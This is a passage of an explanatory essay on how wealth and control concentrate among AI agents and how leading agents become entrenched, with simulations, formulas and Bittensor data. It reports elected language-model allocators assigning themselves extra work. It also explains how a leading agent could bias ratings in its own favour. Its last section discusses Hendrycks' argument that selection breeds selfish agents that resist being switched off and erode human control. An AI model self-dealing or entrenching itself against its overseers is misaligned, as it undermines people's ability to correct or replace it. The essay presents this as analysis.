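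With this much luck involved, a more skilled agent can remain poorer than a less skilled one for many rounds. If one of two agents grows 1 per cent a round faster on average, it has a 64 per cent chance of being the richer one after 100 rounds and an 87 per cent chance after 1,000.

### Early luck that lasts

Chance has a more permanent effect when it decides which agent builds up a record. The standard model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Similarly, a client might give each new job to one of two agents with a probability proportional to the number of jobs each has done. If both start with one job on record, whichever gets the next job has a two in three chance of getting the one after that.

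The two agents' shares of the work eventually settle, but every division is equally likely. Although the agents are equally good, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters of the jobs. If both start with ten jobs on record, this chance falls to about 2 per cent.

Among the investing agents, fortunes keep changing and inequality keeps rising. In the urn, each new job changes an agent's share less as the records grow, so an agent that won 700 of the first 1,000 jobs will nearly always end up with 67 to 73 per cent of all jobs. Inequality also stops growing. If many agents each start with one job, the busiest 1 per cent eventually do about 6 per cent of the work, and the Gini coefficient settles near 0.5.

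In the urn, an agent's chance of getting the next job is proportional to its record, so large and small agents have the same expected percentage growth. If the client instead chooses with a probability proportional to the square of each agent's record, an agent that leads by two jobs to one has an 80 per cent chance of getting the next job. Under this rule, one agent eventually gets every new job.

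Money has a weaker effect when it buys repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and the agent keeps the first answer that passes a reliable check. The agent solves 50 per cent of tasks with one attempt, 75 per cent with two and 87.5 per cent with three. Each extra attempt adds less, so an additional unit of money helps a poor agent more than a rich one.

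Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, worry that people and companies with more money could get more powerful agents, which would earn them still more. They cite a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. This supports the step in their argument from capability to earnings. How quickly an advantage compounds also depends on how much extra capability the additional earnings buy.

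### An elected agent that hands out work

Control over who gets work can also concentrate resources. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed six initially identical agents in each of 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its language model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent could earn energy from a puzzle only if it was assigned the puzzle and solved it. Agents could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

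The main comparison used 12 of the worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek. In six worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to assign the puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles assigned to each agent so far and one for each agent's current energy.

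The power to assign work raised this measure by 0.085 (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.133). The effect was larger for GPT (0.122) than for DeepSeek (0.047). Of the 400 ways to relabel the worlds, only ten produce a difference this large, which gives a p-value of 0.025. Elected agents with this power also assigned themselves more work, by 0.29 on the study's index.

However, the elected allocators still gave work to other agents. Compared with random assignment, days on which nobody received work fell by 2.7 per world, and the longest any agent went without work fell from an average of 5.7 days to 4.2. Access to work became only slightly less equal, as its Gini coefficient rose by 0.020, while the Gini coefficient for energy rose by 0.149.

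The energy result depends on very few events. Agents in the 12 worlds solved 62 puzzles, about five per world, and each earned about 15 units on average, enough for five days' upkeep. Agents that dropped out counted as having zero energy, so the timing of a few failures could noticeably change a world's score. With only six worlds in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The agents never reproduced, so the experiment concerns how resources became concentrated and doesn't show what would have spread if the richest agents had been copied.

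In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences, and all the agents lasted until day 25. On half of the days, elected allocators favoured agents that had already received more work, compared with 13 per cent of days in the main experiment. The longest exclusion was 3.75 days longer than in matched worlds. Work can therefore become concentrated even when agents aren't struggling to survive, though exclusion may have increased partly because all six agents were still competing for three puzzles.

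### When wealth reflects useful work

In the 1990s, Eric Baum designed a system in which programs get rich by helping to solve a problem. He named it the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices combine knowledge that no central planner could gather. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version in which small programs bid for the right to act. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps any reward that follows, a rule that *Economy of Minds* later adopted.

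For example, an agent might pay 10 units for control and move the problem closer to a solution. A second agent then pays the first 30 for control, solves the problem and collects a reward of 50. Each makes a profit of 20.

An agent's bid cannot exceed its wealth, so a poor agent may lose an auction even if it has the best plan. An agent with more than ten times a standard sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that sum as starting capital, and typically receives a tenth of the copy's later profits. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital. On puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks to match a target stack, the evolved programs solved almost all problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods could handle at most eight blocks.

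Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to three rules: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and every unit that one agent pays goes to another. Under these rules, a new agent can profit only by bringing more reward into the system or by exploiting agents that make bad deals and will soon go broke.

In tests without some of these rules, agents that could create money found ways to collect it without solving the problems. For instance, if a system credited each agent with the next bid but never charged the bidder, two agents could get rich by taking turns bidding for control without doing anything useful. When money drained away too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

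Property rights also mattered. In the normal system, an agent can keep control by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. When Baum and Durdanovic replaced this rule with a lottery in which higher bids only improved an agent's chances, the resulting systems never solved problems with more than six blocks. Earlier systems that shared a reward among all active agents had a similar weakness, since an agent could profit by being active at the right moment even if it made the result worse.

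*Economy of Minds* used language models instead of small programs to test whether one versatile agent would take over. It added an agent with access to every tool to a population of specialists with one tool each, and gave them financial research questions. The versatile agent briefly multiplied after 11 or 12 tasks but then fell back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist each grew to between five and eight agents. This is only one test, but it shows that broader abilities need not lead to a monopoly.

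### Systems that pay according to stake

Some computer networks deliberately link income to wealth. In a proof-of-stake network, participants lock up tokens as a deposit, called a stake. Those with larger stakes more often get to update the network's shared ledger and collect the reward. If everyone adds their rewards to their stakes, the process is a Pólya urn with a very large number of balls. Each reward is tiny compared with the existing stakes, so chance hardly changes the initial distribution of shares. High concentration in such a network may therefore result more from who bought tokens early than from compounding luck.

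Measured concentration depends heavily on what is counted. *GPoS* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.5 for all the networks it examined and 0.88 for Ethereum, but these coefficients measure inequality between countries, and one country may contain thousands of stakeholders. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) reports that counting by staking pool makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. Lido, for example, is one pool but divides its stake fairly evenly among 29 separate operators.

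Bittensor applies payment by stake to AI. It pays "miners" for running AI models and "validators" for scoring the miners' work. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 121,567 wallets in Bittensor's 64 submarkets, called subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake, and the best-paid 1 per cent received 24 per cent of the rewards. The table shows the correlations between stake, reward and performance.

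| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

The miners' figures suggest that money went to those with large stakes much more than to those who did good work. The validators' figures are harder to interpret, because their performance score measures how closely they agree with a median weighted by stake. A validator with a large stake pulls this median towards its own opinion, so it tends to score well.

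Concentrated stake also gives a few participants control over how miners are judged. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake. If their owners colluded, they could decide which miners counted as good.

Lui and Sun found less concentration in older and larger subnets. Compounding luck would make concentration rise with time, but new participants may have diluted the early holders' shares. The correlations also do not show that rewards created the large stakes, because people can buy tokens and holders can entrust theirs to a validator. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a company in the same field, and their data end the day before Bittensor substantially changed how it values subnets.

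### Whether to concentrate resources

If one invoice agent catches 90 per cent of errors and another catches 80, splitting the work evenly catches 85 per cent, and giving it all to the better agent catches 90. *Economy of Minds* provides some evidence that favouring successful agents helps. On the financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 33.5 for a version that did not create variants of its rich agents. But a version that did not replace failed agents with new variants averaged 26.0 per cent, so the system also depended on introducing new agents.

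The gain from favouring rich agents depends on how much of their wealth is due to skill. Suppose the investing agents' average growth rates differ with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a round, while luck still has a standard deviation of 20. The share of the variation in log wealth that comes from skill is then

n × 0.01² / (n × 0.01² + 0.2²)

which is 20 per cent after 100 rounds and 50 per cent after 400. After 100 rounds, the richest 1 per cent can expect to grow about 1.2 percentage points a round faster than average. Giving them more money is therefore worthwhile, but a firm that could identify the most skilled 1 per cent directly would gain 2.7 points.

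Concentration also has drawbacks that don't appear in this average. A fault in one agent affects more of the work, and the firm stops learning about agents it no longer funds, including good ones that were unlucky. A rich agent may gain influence over the rules, as large validators have in Bittensor. A firm can avoid some of these problems by giving its best agents more work without letting them keep the profits. It still gets most of the benefit of their skill, but their past luck doesn't increase the budget they control.

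### Equal budgets, resets and taxes

Giving every agent the same starting budget does not prevent wealth from gathering in a few of them. The investing agents started with equal wealth and still reached a Gini coefficient of 0.84. Resetting their wealth every 25 rounds would keep the coefficient from rising above 0.52, but it would also erase evidence of their skill unless the firm kept a separate record of their results.

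Tomašev and colleagues propose equal budgets for a different purpose, to stop people with weaker AI agents from losing out. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

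Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better or make better use of what it buys. Suppose one agent gets 100 units of value from its monthly budget and a weaker one gets 80. If both reinvest everything and the same percentage gap recurs each month, the weaker agent will have 11 per cent as much as the stronger one after ten months. If every user instead receives a fresh, equal budget each month and cannot carry over earlier gains, the gap stays at 20 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues mention refreshing credits like this, mainly so that the allocation can follow people's changing priorities.

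A tax can limit accumulation without erasing all differences in wealth. Suppose the firm takes 2 per cent of every investing agent's wealth each round and shares the proceeds equally. The Gini coefficient then settles near 0.5, and the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent settles near 14 per cent. A rare agent that grows 1 per cent a round faster than the others would eventually have about twice the expected wealth of a typical agent. With an advantage of more than about 2 per cent, it would keep increasing its share despite the tax.

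There is little evidence from working systems. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. On 19 October 2026, the top four agents had 97.2 per cent of the total activity score. The platform then changed its tax, its rewards and the way some agents chose their actions. By 22 October the top four had about half, and their share stayed there for the remaining three days of the study.

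The tax probably did not cause this fall, because the new tax was gentler on high earners. The top rate went down from 98 to 75 per cent, while the lowest earnings, previously untaxed, were taxed at 25 per cent. Even the size of the fall is uncertain. Lei and Lei describe the score as cumulative, so unless agents could lose points, the total must have nearly doubled in about three days. This could happen on a new platform, but a change in how the platform calculated scores would also explain it. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform.

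### What splitting into several identities does

An owner can avoid many of these limits by running several agents under different names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The table compares an owner who uses one identity with one who divides the same resources among ten identities. The tax on earnings is AITRAP's new one.

| Rule | One identity | Ten identities |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may hold more than 5% of all resources | Can hold 5% | Can hold 50% |
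| Every agent starts with 100 credits | Receives 100 | Receives 1,000 |
| Influence equals the square root of stake, with a total stake of 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Daily earnings taxed at 25% up to 200, 50% from 200 to 400 and 75% above that, with total earnings of 800 | Keeps 350 | Keeps 600 |
| Flat tax of 2% on wealth of 100 | Pays 2 | Pays 2 |
| Reward of 5% on a stake of 100 | Receives 5 | Receives 5 |

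An owner gains by splitting into two identities whenever the two halves get more in total than the whole would. Strictly proportional rules remove this advantage, which is one reason to pay in proportion to stake, but they don't make shares more equal. The flat tax reduces inequality only because the firm shares out the proceeds equally, so an owner with ten identities would collect ten payments.

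Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake in Bittensor at the 88th percentile. They report that this would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority in the median subnet. But they applied the cap to data from a period when holders had no reason to split their tokens among several wallets. If large holders split their tokens in response to the cap, a majority would require more wallets but perhaps no more people.

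Splitting also makes concentration hard to measure. When Lei and Lei merged AITRAP accounts that apparently belonged to the same entity, the top four's share at the end of the study rose from 49.4 to 56.7 per cent.

To prevent such splitting, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. A system could issue it based on an iris scan or on connections to people it has already verified. Limits would then apply to each person instead of each agent. This works less well if people can sell or lend their credentials, and it does not settle how much a company with thousands of employees should receive.

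A firm that runs all its own agents does not need to identify their owners, but copying can have the same effect as splitting. If all twenty agents in a population run the same prompt, copies of that prompt can together hold all the resources, even with a limit of 5 per cent per agent. The firm would therefore have to apply the limit to the whole lineage.

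## When leading agents become hard to displace

A leading agent or lineage is entrenched if it keeps its lead after a better one appears or the measure used to compare agents changes. An agent can do all of a firm's work without being entrenched. Suppose a firm tests its agents every Friday and gives all of the next week's invoices to the one with the highest score. The leader will lose all its work the first time another agent does better. Suppose another firm splits its invoices among several agents under three-year contracts. Its leader has only 40 per cent of the work, but it is entrenched because it will keep that share even if a much better agent appears next month.

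### A test for entrenchment

A firm can test for entrenchment by adding an agent that beats the leader under equal conditions, or by changing the measure so that a different agent should win. It then times how long the old leader keeps its share.

A better agent takes time to spread even when nothing holds it back, so the result should be compared with a benchmark. If the newcomer starts with 5 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies per agent each round than the leader, the leader should still have 88 per cent after ten rounds. The two should draw level after about 31 rounds. A leader that still had 88 per cent after 31 rounds would probably be entrenched.

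A leading agent can also keep its place by chance. Suppose a firm replaces all twenty of its agents every round and draws the parents at random, with a 10 per cent advantage for the better type. If the better type starts as a single agent, it has less than a one in five chance of taking over, because it usually dies out while it is still rare. The firm can reduce this risk by repeating the test or by starting with several copies of the better type.

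### When the alternatives have died out

A leading agent is hardest to displace when no competing agents remain. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculate how quickly selection reaches this point. They define takeover time as the number of rounds it takes for copies of the best agent to fill a population that started with only one such agent, assuming copying introduces no changes.

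In tournaments of size s, a place in the next round goes to an inferior agent only if all s entrants are inferior. If inferior agents have a share Q in one round, they therefore have Q^s in the next, and Q^(s^t) after t rounds. In a population of n agents, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Setting the later share equal to 1/n, so that one inferior agent remains, gives approximately

takeover time = (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s

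For 100 agents and tournaments of two, this is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about nine rounds. For 10,000 agents it is only about 17 rounds, so a large population gives little protection, and the choice of selection rule matters much more.

| Rule, with 100 agents | Takeover time in rounds |
|---|---|
| Tournaments of two | 9 |
| Tournaments of five | 4 |
| Replacing the worst agent with a copy of a random one, 100 times a round | 5 |
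| Copying in proportion to scores, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 460 |

Proportional copying is slow because the best agents eventually compete mainly with others that are almost as good. Removing the worst agent is fast, even though the firm doesn't favour better agents when choosing which to copy, because the best agent's copies are never removed while worse agents remain.

Chance alone can also eliminate the alternatives. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, propose a "noise takeover time" to measure how long this takes. If a firm has twenty equally good agents and replaces them all every round with copies of randomly chosen parents, one founder's descendants will make up the whole population after somewhat fewer than 40 rounds on average.

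The loss matters when the measure of success changes. Suppose a firm rewards short answers until no careful prompts remain, then starts rewarding accuracy. If one rewrite in 200 restores the careful habit and the firm makes ten rewrites a round, the first careful agent will take about 20 rounds to appear. If the habit needs two changes at once, each with a one in 200 chance and neither useful alone, the wait is about 4,000 rounds. Goldberg and Deb likewise note that the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of parts that have to come together.

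In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a single founder's descendants usually took over when agents paid for tokens, but nobody tested whether they were entrenched. Continuing those runs under the rule that fined wrong answers could test this. Accuracy might recover quickly, because rewriting alone may raise it.

### When a newcomer needs a critical share

Agents that must work together may keep an inferior method because each needs the others to use the same one. Suppose agents meet in pairs and exchange data using either an old or a new protocol. Two agents with the old protocol earn 2 points each, two with the new one earn 3 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing.

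If a share x of the agents uses the new protocol, those agents average 3x points and the others average 2 × (1 − x). The new protocol does better only when

3x > 2 × (1 − x)

which means that x must exceed 40 per cent. Below that, selection removes the new protocol, even though everyone would earn half as much again if all of them switched. In general, the critical share is the old payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs. A new protocol that paid ten times as much as the old one would still need 9 per cent.

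The calculation assumes that agents meet at random. If users of the new protocol mostly meet each other, they can spread from a much smaller share. While they are rare, their average payoff is 3 times the fraction of their meetings that are with each other, and users of the old protocol earn about 2. The new protocol can therefore spread from almost nothing if that fraction is more than two thirds.

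### How language-model agents abandon a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last few interactions, usually five, but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models tested they did so within about 15 rounds.

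The researchers then started populations in which every agent remembered only one name, either Q or M, and added committed agents that always used the other. Populations left to choose for themselves settled on M more often than Q, although individual agents showed no clear preference at first. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
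|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 result is an example of a large share without entrenchment. Every agent started out using Q, yet the population moved to M without any committed agents. The same model was quite resistant to moving from M to Q.

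For Claude, both names were equally hard to overturn. Its initial preference was weak, since 26 of its 40 free runs ended in M, a split that could be due to chance.

Because the two names had equal payoffs, the formula above would give a critical share of 50 per cent. Most of the measured shares are lower, probably because the committed agents never changed their choice while the others reacted to recent experience. With five committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent has about a 7 per cent chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed. If it then changes its choice, it helps convert others. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which about 25 per cent of a human group had to be committed, and theoretical models that give 10 to 40 per cent.

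For most of the models, the researchers counted only changes completed within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs each and a shorter memory. The models are old, and their agents changed by remembering past interactions, not by being copied or removed. Since neither name was better, the study measures how stable a convention is, which is only part of the test for entrenchment. A version in which agents received a larger reward for using the new name would complete the test.

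A low critical share also makes good conventions vulnerable to attack. If five agents out of 24 can replace a convention, an attacker needs to control only five.

### Records, users and habits

A leader can also benefit from having been used before. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur described how this locks in a technology. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

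Suppose half of all clients find agent A worth 5 points more than agent B, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. Each client an agent serves adds 1 point to its value for later clients, perhaps by contributing templates they can use. At first, clients follow their own preferences. After 36 clients on average, one agent happens to lead by six, and from then on every client chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other.

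A better newcomer then has to overcome the advantage the leader has gained from all its past clients. If agent C is worth 20 points more than A to every client, but A has already had 50 clients, the next client still chooses A. The next client would choose C if the value added by past clients stopped growing at 15 points, or if C could use the templates made for A. Lock-in therefore depends on how long an agent's value keeps growing with use and whether a competitor can share the gains.

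Records can delay a newcomer even without such returns. Suppose the probability that a client chooses an agent is proportional to the number of jobs it has done times its quality. The leader has done 1,000 jobs, and the newcomer has done one but is twice as good. Whenever the leader's record grows tenfold, the newcomer's grows about a hundredfold. The newcomer catches up when each has done about a million jobs.

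A client who always chooses the agent with the best estimated quality may never try the newcomer. The earlier counting formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives an agent with no record an estimated success rate of 50 per cent. If the leader's rate is 90 per cent, the newcomer would need nine successes in a row to overtake it, but it can't achieve them without getting work.

Firms also adapt their software to the agent they already use, which can hide a newcomer's advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' Polyglot tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0 per cent of the tasks with the original agent code, while o3-mini solved 14.2 per cent. With code that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved for it, o3-mini solved 30.7 per cent. If a firm already ran o3-mini with the evolved code and tried Claude with the original code, it would see a lead of only 1.3 points instead of 17.8.

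It might reasonably keep the old model if switching were expensive, but it would not learn how well Claude could do with code evolved for Claude. In a fair test for entrenchment, the new model therefore gets about as much tuning as the old one had.

### When leaders influence the measure

A leader that helps to decide who gets work can hold on to its position despite doing worse. Suppose agents rate one another out of ten, and the firm weights each rating by the rater's share of past earnings. Honest raters give the leader 7 and a newcomer 9. The leader gives itself 10 and the newcomer 5. If the leader's ratings have a weight of w, the results are

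leader: 10w + 7 × (1 − w) = 7 + 3w

newcomer: 5w + 9 × (1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The leader stays ahead if w is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If high ratings bring more work and therefore more weight, the leader's control over the ratings will grow.

The leader need not intend any of this. A firm might use its best agent to grade the others, or treat that agent's past answers as the correct ones. A newcomer that finds errors the leader misses would then lose marks for finding them. Changing the grading criteria would not help if the leader also applied the new ones.

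Direct control of work can have a similar effect. The elected allocators in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds gave themselves more puzzles, though nobody introduced a better agent to see whether it could displace them. Such a test would need a performance measure and a supply of work that are both outside the leader's control.

### A town where money stopped moving

A stable wealth ranking among agents may look like entrenchment even if the rich have no power to protect their position. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town based on the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, in 91 runs covering about 2.4 million decisions. The town's 100 language-model agents worked shifts and bought food, and some ran businesses, for up to 26 simulated weeks.

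Regmi and colleagues measured how much agents' wealth ranks changed by correlating their ranks at the start and end of a run. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and one near 0 means the final ranks were unrelated to the starting ranks. They also measured the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution, which would be 80 per cent if the final order were random.

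| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents that changed fifth | Gini coefficient at the end | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

The agents' ranking seems fixed after two weeks, but after 26 it has changed considerably and wealth is slightly more equal, although only one run lasted that long. Regmi and colleagues point out that most simulations of this kind stop after a week or two, so researchers could easily mistake slow change for no change.

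The agents' starting wealth probably explains most of the early stability. Median wealth was about 24,000 rupees, while two weeks' wages came to about 2,600 rupees per agent. An agent that earned twice the average would hardly have moved up the ranking in that time.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each agent's wealth changes every week by a random amount that has nothing to do with how rich it is, the correlation between starting and later wealth after t weeks is

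1 / √(1 + k × t)

where k is the variance of a week's changes divided by the variance of starting wealth. Choosing k to match the two-week result gives 0.038. The formula then predicts correlations of 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.71 after 26, close to the observed 0.832 and 0.752. It treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, so the match is only approximate. Still, small random changes on top of very unequal starting balances could produce about as much persistence as the town showed, without any advantage for the rich.

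A cash transfer supports the same conclusion. In nine of the two-week runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, the recipients still had 96.7 per cent of the resulting gain over the other agents. They had spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of such a windfall. The recipients kept the money because agents in this town spent very little. They should have lost it if something in the town had been pushing poorer agents back to their old positions.

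Businesses also passed little of their extra revenue on to workers. Raising tourist arrivals twelvefold multiplied business revenue by 4.6, but wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent. Businesses changed the price of only about 0.3 per cent of their menu items, partly because agents rarely used the tool for setting prices. Hardly any business tried to undercut another, so the established ones faced no serious competition.

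Money in the town had therefore largely stopped moving, but it is still unclear whether the town's leaders were entrenched. One test would be to give a few poor agents a better language model and see whether they overtake richer ones. The choice of model clearly matters. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b for every agent, the share of agents that moved from one fifth to another rose from roughly 21 to 34 per cent, a 62 per cent increase. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic results, but with only six matched pairs of runs for each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

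### How quickly leading models lose the lead

The leading language model has changed often in recent years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

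Some of these changes in the lead were very small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. A later version of Epoch AI's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, with margins of error that overlap almost completely.

Other changes replaced a model with its successor. From December 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and each scored higher than the one before. Counted as a single lineage, these releases show one developer extending its lead, though they would look like rapid turnover if each model were counted separately. Epoch AI notes in a separate comparison that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

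The frequent changes in first place are evidence against one kind of entrenchment, since leading developers have not prevented competitors from building better models. But a capability index does not measure whether a leader keeps its users after a better model appears. A model loses first place on the index as soon as a better one is scored, even if its users have not switched.

Suppose 10 per cent of users reconsider their choice each month and always pick the best model available. A leader that was overtaken would still have half its users six and a half months later. A new leader that stayed on top for seven weeks would win only about 16 per cent of all users in that time. The lead in capability could therefore change several times a year while shares of use changed slowly. Testing for entrenchment in this market would require data on how long users stay with a model after a better one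 becomes available at a similar price.

### Keeping alternatives available

The cheapest way to preserve alternatives is to store them. If the underlying model is still available, a firm can reload a prompt from a file years after the last agent using it was shut down. The firm must then find out which stored prompt suits its new needs, so it might retest a sample of old ones whenever it changes how it measures agents' performance.

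An archive can also help find better agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeping weaker agents eligible as parents led to a better final agent. The firm can do the same without lowering the quality of its work if it uses only its best agent for real tasks.

Keeping an archive of earlier agents makes the search more expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run on SWE-bench with the archive cost more than twice the 10,000 dollars for a version that kept only the latest agent. Part of the difference may be because the archive led to more promising agents, which the system gives longer and more expensive tests. With the archive, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent without it.

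Protected niches preserve variety among working agents. For example, a firm could divide twenty agents into four groups of five and copy the best agent in each group, instead of the best four overall. If skill varies normally and the firm can measure it exactly, the average skill of the chosen parents falls from 1.33 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, but no lineage can spread beyond its own group. Niches also help newcomers that need a critical share of the population to succeed, because agents with a new protocol can work mainly with one another until enough others adopt it.

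Goldberg and Deb also suggest niches, as well as selecting gently at first and more strongly later. Gentle selection keeps alternatives in the population for longer, but also bad agents. A firm that controls every agent can avoid the problem of critical shares by switching them all to the new protocol on the same day.

Reserved trials give new agents a track record. Suppose a firm handles 2,000 invoices a week, and its leading agent catches 90 per cent of errors. Each week the firm gives a new agent 100 invoices, each with one known error. Most new agents catch 70 per cent of the errors, but one in twenty catches 95 per cent. Because the trials take up 5 per cent of the work, they usually lower the firm's average from 90 to 89 per cent.

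The firm will wait about 20 weeks for one of the better agents, which will have a 97 per cent chance of catching more than 90 of the 100 errors. By then, the firm will have lost the equivalent of 20 percentage points for one week to the trials. Switching to the better agent gains 5 points every week, so the firm makes up the loss in about four weeks. If only one new agent in 1,000 were better, the wait would be about 20 years, and the trials would probably not be worthwhile.

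Trials help newcomers only if a good result leads to more work. A newcomer that passes but then has to compete on the length of its record is hardly better off than before. The firm also has to limit how often one owner can enter, since an owner could otherwise keep submitting the same agent under new names until it passed by luck.

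## Would selection produce self-serving AI?

A leading agent would be harder to displace if it protected its position at people's expense. Researchers disagree about whether selection tends to produce such agents. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it does. In later teaching slides (Hendrycks, 2024), he reasons that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

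The second step claims both that AI agents meet the conditions for natural selection and that competition makes selection strong enough to override what developers want. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an accounting agent that nobody dares to switch off because it is so entangled in a firm's daily work.

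### How Darwinian the process is

The easiest claim to defend is that AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since agents differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its architecture and training methods from earlier models.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant this in *The Selfish Machine?*, but they object that the conditions are easy to meet and that populations meeting them can evolve in very different ways. They compare such populations using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places each population along several dimensions. These include how faithfully copies resemble their originals, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success (which lets a lineage improve step by step), and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on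 accident. Most wild animals and plants are standard cases of natural selection on these dimensions. Other populations are marginal cases. For example, an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

The invoice firm's agents are a long way from the standard case.

| | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | The invoice firm's agents |
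|---|---|---|
| How changes arise | Mostly rare, random copying errors | A language model rewrites the whole prompt |
| Where traits come from | Usually one parent, sometimes unrelated bacteria | One parent, plus anything an engineer pastes in |
| Who decides what spreads | Nobody | The firm |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages share improvements freely. Suppose a rival firm copies the invoice agent's method for spotting duplicate bills but nothing else from its prompt. The method spreads without benefiting the agent that invented it. Any bad habit in the prompt stays behind, whereas it would have spread if the rival had copied the whole agent.

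The same sharing can make evolution faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model could similarly work out which function it lacked, then find the code and add it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, adds that AI systems could pass on improvements they acquired while running, which most organisms cannot do. An engineer's foresight and a model's rewriting therefore make the process less Darwinian, but not slower or safer. They also make it risky to assume that AI agents will evolve the same traits as wild animals.

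### Whether competition overrides what people want

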